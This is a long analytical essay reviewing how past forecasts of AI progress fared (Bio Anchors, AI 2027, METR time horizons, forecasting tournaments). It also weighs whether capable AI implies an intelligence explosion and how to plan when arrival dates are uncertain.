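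In the spring of 2026, AI came close to another of the panel's forecasts. Panelists forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

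### Money, attention and the wider world

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue even more than test scores. In the AI Digest survey, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025. Epoch AI put the true figure at $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the gap. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion.

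Yet these respondents were some of the most enthusiastic forecasters, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. *AI 2027* was also too low on this measure. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by Todd's count Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. Todd's own forecast may have been too high. His median was $225 billion for the leading companies combined by the end of 2026.

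The same enthusiasts overestimated how much the public would care. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by late 2026, and Todd judges that they were right.

An older tournament shows a similar split. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from the site Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters had underestimated results on tests of AI ability and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. He doubted that some of these measures were informative about AI. For example, one counted the world's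 top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in some other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. So the low forecasts for AI don't come from a general reluctance to expect technical progress.

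This pattern fits Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect transformative AI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. Revenue is an exception, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than even the people who expect it soon had predicted.

### How sure the forecasters were

A group's forecasts can show that it is overconfident before anyone knows the right answers. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to answer thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) found that on one question, about what percentage of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest, no possible result could fall inside more than half of the ranges. Readers could have answered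 "between 0% and 100%", but they chose narrow ranges that contradicted each other. He saw the same overconfidence in readers who expected AGI soon and in those who thought AI was a fad.

The AI Digest respondents did better. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. The average over all seven questions was 77%, close to the 80% expected. Only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. The AI Digest questions also covered just one year and were mostly about tests with published scores to start from, while many of Carlini's covered longer periods and had less data behind them. Predicting the date of a singularity is much more like answering Carlini's questions.

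### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Superforecasters were the most cautious about AI in 2022, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median did not beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions suited the formula because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

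Superforecasters no longer stand out as the cautious group. In the spring of 2026, those on the LEAP panel expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters' estimates of AI's impact by 2040 had also risen about twice as much as the experts' over the previous nine months. Anyone who moved a superforecaster's 2026 estimate towards earlier dates because of the 2022 results would be correcting a mistake that superforecasters had already begun to correct.

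Accuracy over a few years has not so far shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 forecast the 2025 test results about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores bring human-level AI any closer. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree in this way, and their predicted dates have been decades apart.

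Other forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but company leaders usually overestimated it a little, in Todd's judgment. He finds that things they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Amodei said that by that autumn this was true of many teams at Anthropic, but it was not true of the software industry as a whole.

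Elon Musk's record is worse. In July 2020 he said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI would be smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years at most. Both deadlines passed. In January 2026 he gave a new deadline of the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He also missed his 2019 promise that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

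These failures are good reasons to give Musk's next date almost no weight as evidence, but they are little evidence about the reliability of forecasters who publish probabilities and explain their revisions. Todd's rule for company leaders also allows very long delays when the predicted wait is long. If six months can turn into eighteen, then the five years Musk predicted in 2020 can turn into fifteen, and his prediction would not fail until 2035.

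### Scenarios and their authors

A scenario is harder to score than answers to a list of questions, but it tests whether the forecaster understood how events are connected. Kokotajlo's first scenario, a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*, did remarkably well. Astral Codex Ten lists some of its misses. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

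*AI 2027*, which he wrote with Lifland and others four years later, includes enough numerical predictions to compare the pace of real events with the story's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that, by the end of 2025, events had moved at about 65% of the story's pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%, and the next month their group gave a range of 70–90%. At 75%, an event the story places two years ahead would take two years and eight months to arrive.

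If all fifteen numerical predictions count equally, progress in 2025 averaged 75% of the predicted pace. But seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep computing power from dominating, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* first averages within each category, which lowers the figure to about 65%.

Individual predictions can also be hard to score. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the best actual score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside reader's assessment, gave the same model's score as 80% and counted the prediction as a near miss. The two figures probably differ because Anthropic also published higher scores for runs in which a model made several attempts at each problem.

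The AI Futures Project was, if anything, too hard on itself when it graded its predictions. One of its lowest marks was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. The project explained that a METR study had since led it to lower its estimate of that speedup for early 2025, when the story begins. Its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the grading showed no progress over the year even though there had been some.

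AI 2027 also made errors that can't be expressed as a difference in pace. It predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead turned out to be two months at most. All the predictions scored so far concern the lead-up to the intelligence explosion, which the scenario places in 2027. Progress could continue at 75% of the predicted speed through the lead-up and then slow down for reasons that the scenario leaves out.

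Another well-known essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Aschenbrenner had expected freely available models to fall far behind, but they did not.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median for the automation of coding had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men had raised their estimates of how fast AI's abilities were growing. Kokotajlo had also lowered his threshold for the length of tasks AI must complete reliably before it can automate coding, from three years of a person's work to one, because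 a new Claude model had impressed him. Only part of the change in his forecast therefore came from a higher estimate of the pace of progress.

Redwood Research revised its forecasts at about the same times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* moved the dates earlier again after several models in a row had beaten expectations. A reader who had followed either group in mid-2025 would have revised in what now looks like the wrong direction. These forecasters were responding in good faith to the latest models, but about a year of results reversed their revisions.

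### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, so she first estimated it by combining several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One started from the computing power of the human brain. Another used all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, took about 10²³.

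She then estimated how fast developers' "effective compute" was growing. This is the amount of computation they can afford, adjusted for improvements in algorithms that let them do more with each operation. If a developer needs R times as much as today, and effective compute multiplies by g every year, the wait in years is

t = log R / log g

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model put the median date for transformative AI in the 2050s. Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her inputs with later data. She was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the huge investment in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate is about 200%. Mainly because of this faster algorithmic progress, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she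 forecast.

If the gap to close is a factor of a trillion, closing it takes 22 years at steady growth of 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's model was more complicated than this, but better inputs have a similar effect on Tom Davidson's later version of it, moving its median from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on a narrow task with a clear score. Progress was in fact faster, apparently because the hardest tasks leave the most room for improvement. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

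A commenter on the review at Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that the image study was the only usable one at the time, so she had little freedom to choose. The commenter answered that when Cotra later moved her date earlier, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The exchange doesn't settle the matter, but if the commenter is right, correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress would not have been enough to correct the forecast.

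*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Alexander is too kind to the Bio Anchors model, because the hard part was estimating the computation needed for AGI. Nobody can check that estimate until AGI exists. So far, only the model's growth rates have been tested against facts. When Alexander calls the model's date twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what forecasters believe now.

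The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges. Because Cotra's median was decades away, wider ranges would have raised the chance of an early date.

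### Whether to correct today's forecasts

Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores in 2022 and again in 2025. Whether their current dates for transformative AI should be moved earlier to correct for this depends on how many separate mistakes they made and whether they are still making them.

Many of the missed questions reflect the same few mistakes. Alexander counts only one clear break in AI's trends since 2020, which came in 2024 with models that reason at length before answering. ChatGPT might count as another surprise, at least for people who answered surveys in 2022. If forecasters were unbiased, two independent surprises would both be toward faster progress a quarter of the time, and three an eighth of the time. Two or three surprises in that direction are therefore some evidence of bias, but much less than dozens of missed questions seem to provide.

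The questions also favour the kind of progress that forecasters underestimate. People write forecasting questions about tests because test results are clear, and AI developers work hard to raise their scores on popular tests. Most of the scorers were also connected to the forecasts. Todd graded himself, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write Epoch AI's review. None of them seems to have been lenient, but they chose what to measure, and they all expect AI to matter a great deal.

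The reasons the forecasts were wrong are a more useful guide. Todd gives two for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought a test score was as likely to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 12%, although the first is a doubling and usually takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had stopped making either mistake, and his forecasts improved, so moving his current dates earlier because of his old errors would correct for them twice.

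There is less evidence that the LEAP panel has caught up with AI progress. AI overtook the panel's programming forecast soon after the survey of late 2025. The panel had raised its estimates of AI's impact by the spring of 2026, but AI still came close to its year-end forecast for software tasks with more than seven months left. This gives some reason to think that the panel's median date for AGI, 2050 if AGI comes this century, is still too late, though it is very hard to say by how much. AI took about a fifth of the time Todd had allowed to nearly reach the FrontierMath score he expected in 2030. Cutting the panel's 24-year wait to a fifth would move its AGI date to 2031, but a mathematics test is a poor model for everything that AGI requires. Correcting Cotra's growth rate roughly halves the wait in the simple calculation above, and halving the panel's wait would give 2038. These two dates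 show how much the adjustment depends on which past error is used to make it, and neither is a forecast.

For the forecasters with the earliest dates, the same record is weak evidence that their dates are too early. If events keep moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, something these forecasters expect in a year will take 13 to 17 months. But their most recent error was to expect too little progress, since their August 2026 model implied that the acceleration METR estimated in November was very unlikely. Past errors therefore justify moving the panel's date earlier by years, perhaps many, and these forecasters' dates by a few months at most, in a direction that isn't clear. Most of the gap between the two groups would remain.

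None of the forecasts scored so far was about AGI itself. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, but that question has yet to be scored. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

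## Why capable AI does not by itself imply a singularity

A forecaster can be right about when AI will match skilled people and still be wrong to expect a singularity. A singularity would also require AI to take over AI research, improve it faster than the remaining problems get harder, and change life far beyond the companies that build it. Doubt about any of these steps is a better reason to discount an early singularity than uncertainty about the date.

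### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the chance of a singularity by the end of 2031. She estimates four probabilities, each on the assumption that everything earlier in the list has happened:

- AI matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks: 60%
- AI companies use it to automate AI research: 80%
- The resulting feedback outruns diminishing returns: 50%
- The results spread through the world before the end of 2031: 50%

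Multiplying these gives 12%. She thinks AGI will probably arrive in time, but a singularity is only a fifth as likely.

This calculation easily goes wrong because people tend to estimate each step separately and forget that success at one step is evidence about the next. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve and put to use. If it is easy, each of the four steps has a 90% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. Each step then looks 60% likely on its own, and multiplying four 60% chances gives 13%. But once AI has matched skilled humans, which is the first step, it is probably the easy kind, and each further success makes that more likely. The remaining steps therefore have chances of 75%, 84% and 88%, which makes the chance of completing all four 33%.

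Dividing the route to a singularity into many steps can also lower the estimated probability too far. Ten steps with a reasonable-looking 80% chance each give a combined probability of about 11%. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". He cites the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance, but he won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages probably has better than even odds at the fifth.

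The list also describes only one route to a singularity. AI might transform industry and science without an intelligence explosion, and *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) questions whether debates about AI safety should centre on one. If other routes have a 5% chance of causing a singularity when this one fails, the forecaster's total probability rises from 12% to about 16%.

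These corrections shrink the discount but do not remove it. The chance that all four steps happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, however closely the steps are connected. The right size for the discount depends on the evidence about each step.

### How much of AI research machines can do

The best-known measure of how close AI is to automating research is METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve for each AI model that predicts the chance of success from the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

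p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. If b is 1, the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A horizon of 27 hours would then mean 80% reliability on tasks of just under seven hours. It would not mean that the model works for 27 hours.

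Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continues, models will complete tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028.

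Some critics doubt the exact horizons. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) noted in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). The model had solved nearly every task in the test, which then contained few very long ones, and METR had often guessed how long those took people instead of measuring it. METR's earlier *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping tasks at eight hours would lower the horizons by 10–15%.

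*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts, and including the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

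For forecasting, the doubling time matters much more than the current length of the horizon. If every horizon estimate is 2.3 times too long, models are 1.2 doublings behind, which delays the date when they can complete a year-long task by only about four months. ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could distort the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. Testing this would require data that METR had not released.

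A larger objection is that the tasks don't resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares horizons estimated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the METR-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

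A constant 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would be much worse for early forecasts, because AI would then be improving more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks. He discusses the possible reply that some of the companies' internal tasks were impossible, which could matter a great deal because no worker could reach 80% reliability if more than a fifth of them were. He also considers whether Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of data, is far ahead.

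AI also improves fastest where a machine can check the answer, because developers can then train a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it automatically for each success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to sharing the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, because the graph measures performance on software engineering.

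METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that AI was improving on tasks that are hard to score.

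Researchers could measure judgement more directly by having AI models and human experts choose experiments on the same problem. The same coding agent would run all the experiments, so differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the result.

A model that beat the experts at this would still be working on a problem someone else had set, whereas designing a new test requires deciding what is worth measuring. AI may be able to carry out much of a research programme before it can choose one, and people would then still have to decide what to study.

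### Whether feedback outruns diminishing returns

Even if AI does all AI research, progress will not necessarily explode. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process with many parts goes only as fast as its slowest essential part, and physical limits eventually stop any trend of improving hardware. Thorstad also points out that in areas such as chess, enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance.

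Computer chips illustrate how ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a regular pace only because the industry kept adding researchers.

Defenders of an intelligence explosion can reply that AI developers could add researchers much faster by running more copies of a model. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research effort so far brings r doublings in the efficiency of AI software. When efficiency doubles, AI does twice as much research per month, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

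Research also needs computing power for experiments. If that supply is fixed, twice as much AI labour may raise research effort by only 41%. Each doubling would then take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. The table shows how long the second doubling takes if the first takes six months.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (r) | Labour is the only limit | Computing power is also a limit |
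|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months |

Progress accelerates in only one of the six cases, the one with strong returns and no shortage of computing power. In that case the doublings would keep getting shorter until something else stopped them. With weak returns, the third doubling would take two years even without a shortage.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) applies this reasoning to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. It divides the feedback into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson concludes that AI was adding labour much faster than he had thought. Progress had sped up even though computing power was growing no faster than before, which he takes as evidence against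 economists who expect a shortage of computing power to cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour.

Davidson thought computing power might still become a bottleneck later. Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs, in which case better ideas would not help much without more chips. He became much more confident that AI research would be automated early, but only moderately more confident in an explosion, which he wrote "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expected automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

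AI could ease the bottleneck by choosing better experiments. If it can learn as much with half the computing power, it can do more research on the same chips. However, these savings may not carry over from small experiments to the ones that use the most computing power.

Davidson's conclusions also depend on how much Anthropic sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put the speed-up at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

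Outsiders can reanalyse only the published points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that these points also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Building a larger model is an ordinary way to improve AI, so on this reading less of the acceleration comes from feedback, though some of it still may.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

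Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability p to what actually comes next. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

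In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

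In *gw's Shortform*, forum contributor gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply all those improvements at once and use the computing power that had become available in the meantime. If the loss fell slowly for two years and then quickly for nine months, the average drop over the whole period is about 0.06 a year, which is nearly three times the earlier rate but much less than seven times.

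This explanation is plausible, and gw presents it as the leading one without claiming to know that it is true. It doesn't exclude feedback, because AI may have helped find the improvements or fix the problem. The loss does avoid one weakness of the time horizons. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. So extra practice on problems with checkable answers cannot explain why OpenAI's loss fell faster.

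### How quickly the results could spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Each happens at its own speed, and a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up the other two.

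Electric motors took decades to raise factory output much, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods planned around steam. Organisations in medicine or transport have good reasons to go slowly, because mistakes there can kill. Some of the knowledge they need comes only from experience in the world, and a drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years however intelligent its designer is.

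This is a strong objection to expecting the whole economy to change within a year or two of AGI. It is weaker against a longer forecast, because AI could help to redesign workplaces, and new companies built around AI would not have to wait for old ones to adapt. It also does not rule out a small number of very capable systems changing the world on their own, for example through weapons or an attempt to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that intelligence does not give a system power unless people hand that power over.

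Demand may also limit the spread of AI. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), the economist John Quiggin compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away, and reposts an argument from his *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). In that review of Kurzweil's book, he accepted that computing might become a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, but asked what people would do with it.

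Computers might do mostly the same things as before, at almost no cost. Computing would then contribute less and less to economic growth, and the rest of the economy would continue as usual. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin estimated that progress in communications, for example, jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990. A few years of growth like that across the economy would be close to a singularity.

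Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, or how much more computing people buy when its price falls. At an elasticity of one, people buy just enough more to offset the lower price, so total spending stays the same. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, total spending on it rises about fourfold at an elasticity of 1.2 and falls to about a quarter at 0.8. Computing keeps a steady share of the economy only if the elasticity stays very close to one, a condition Quiggin called a "knife-edge". In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one.

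He also suggested that it might stay near one because in some problems, such as weather forecasting, each further improvement takes many times more computing power than the last. This resembles Thorstad's point about chess, but here it limits what customers gain from cheaper computing.

Quiggin's argument explains how AI could become extremely good at some things without transforming the economy. It does not explain why superhuman AI itself should be twenty years away, and the comparison with fusion offers little support for that claim. A fusion plant is worth nothing to customers until it supplies electricity, while people already pay for AI and use it to prove theorems. The comparison is more useful as a warning about promises. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025), a long-time supporter of fusion, finds the assurance that "utopia is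 just one round of investment away" familiar.

By the end of November, Quiggin sounded less certain. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he wrote that if superintelligent agents become a reality, they will make AI grow so fast that it takes over the economy. In the alternative he described, AI transforms a few fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves others largely unaffected, and companies lose most of the money they have invested in data centres. He found the alternative "a bit more plausible", but added that no one could tell for sure.

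The economic record so far fits Quiggin's alternative better, since Todd judged that AI had not greatly affected economy-wide output or employment by late 2026. A large effect would be hard to miss. Output per hour in American businesses has grown by about 2.1% a year on average since the late 1940s. If AI halved the time needed for 5% of all work within a year, that alone would raise output per hour by about 2.6%.

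Growth in total output is a worse guide than growth in output per hour, because building data centres adds to total output immediately, whether or not anyone later uses them productively.

The lack of a large economic effect is good evidence that AI had not yet transformed most work by late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what was happening inside AI companies, which employ a tiny share of the workforce. Computers also spread for years before they had much effect on measured productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

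### Telling a feedback loop from fast progress

In an explosion, each doubling takes less time than the last, even though developers are not adding computing power any faster. Growth with a steady doubling time is therefore not an explosion, however short that time is. Several observations could show whether an explosion has begun.

| Observation | Early feedback loop | Fast but ordinary progress |
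|---|---|---|
| Time taken by each doubling of AI's abilities | Keeps shrinking | Levels off or grows |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Goes on falling quickly | Slows once OpenAI has caught up |
| Research teams limited to last year's AI | Fall further behind with each new model | Fall behind by a small, stable amount |
| Choosing research problems | AI proposes problems that experts adopt | AI excels mainly when people set the problem |

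The time horizons do not yet show shrinking doubling times. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. A doubling every 3.6 months is also almost exactly tenfold a year, so by November growth had neither slowed as predicted nor clearly accelerated. This is only weak evidence against feedback, because METR's horizons cover public models and AI companies have stronger unreleased ones.

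A company could test for feedback directly by giving some randomly chosen research teams only older AI for a few months, with the same computing power as everyone else. If those teams made nearly as much progress as the others, AI could not be responsible for most of the acceleration. If they made half as much, and the gap widened when the test was repeated with newer models, the acceleration would be hard to explain without feedback. The company would have to judge progress by the quality of the resulting models, because AI can easily increase the number of experiments or lines of code without improving the research.

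## Planning when the date is unknown

A reader who cuts a forecaster's 40% chance of transformative AI within four years to 10% may still have good reason to prepare for it. To decide, she also needs to know what she would give up by taking a precaution, how much harm it would prevent, and what happens if she takes it and transformative AI arrives much later.

### When a 10% chance is enough

Suppose a government accepts the 10% figure and is considering two precautions against separate harms. Training emergency staff costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm if AI arrives within four years. Replacing vulnerable computer systems costs $20 billion and would prevent $80 billion of harm in the same case. Neither precaution helps if AI arrives later.

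The expected benefit of the training is 10% of $50 billion, or $5 billion, so it is well worth the cost. The new computer systems have an expected benefit of $8 billion, which doesn't justify spending $20 billion. At the forecaster's 40%, both precautions would be worthwhile. So the reader's discount changes whether the government should buy the computer systems, but not whether it should train its staff.

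Acting on an early date can also do damage if the date proves wrong. The public may ignore the next warning, for example, or a new rule may hold back a useful technology. If a precaution costs C, prevents harm B when AI arrives early, and does damage F when it doesn't, it is worthwhile when

p × B > C + (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability of an early arrival. In other words, p has to be higher than (C + F) / (B + F).

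| Damage from a false alarm | Probability needed to justify training staff | Probability needed to justify new computer systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 25% |
| $2 billion | 6% | 27% |
| $6 billion | 12.5% | 30% |
| $10 billion | 18% | 33% |

At a 10% probability, the government should train its staff only if a false alarm would do less than about $4.4 billion of damage. A sceptic who wants the government to do nothing would therefore do better to show that the damage would exceed this figure than to repeat that nobody knows the date.

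When the possible harm is human extinction, B becomes so large that even a small probability seems to justify a great sacrifice. Colbourn (2026), in *AI risk timelines*, therefore argues that the deadline for a global treaty against superintelligence should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not the median date. He put the 10% date in 2026. He is right that the median is a poor deadline for preventing a disaster, but that doesn't make 10% the right threshold for every measure. The treaty's value also depends on whether countries would obey it and how likely AGI is to be fatal, and people disagree about both at least as much as they disagree about dates.

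### Spreading effort across early and late dates

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, is about how to plan when the range of possible dates is very wide. He warns against picking a convenient date from the range and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is upon us, when only blunt and hasty responses will be left.

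Instead, he wants people to divide their effort between early and late arrival, giving early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would warrant because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety do too much, and may be betting on an early date instead of just hedging against one.

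Plans for a late arrival need to allow for a changed world as well as more time. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as in 2026. By 2035, a financial crash may have ruined today's leading AI companies, China may be making its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore advises people to be less attached to plans that depend on today's leaders, and less willing to compromise their own values to please those leaders.

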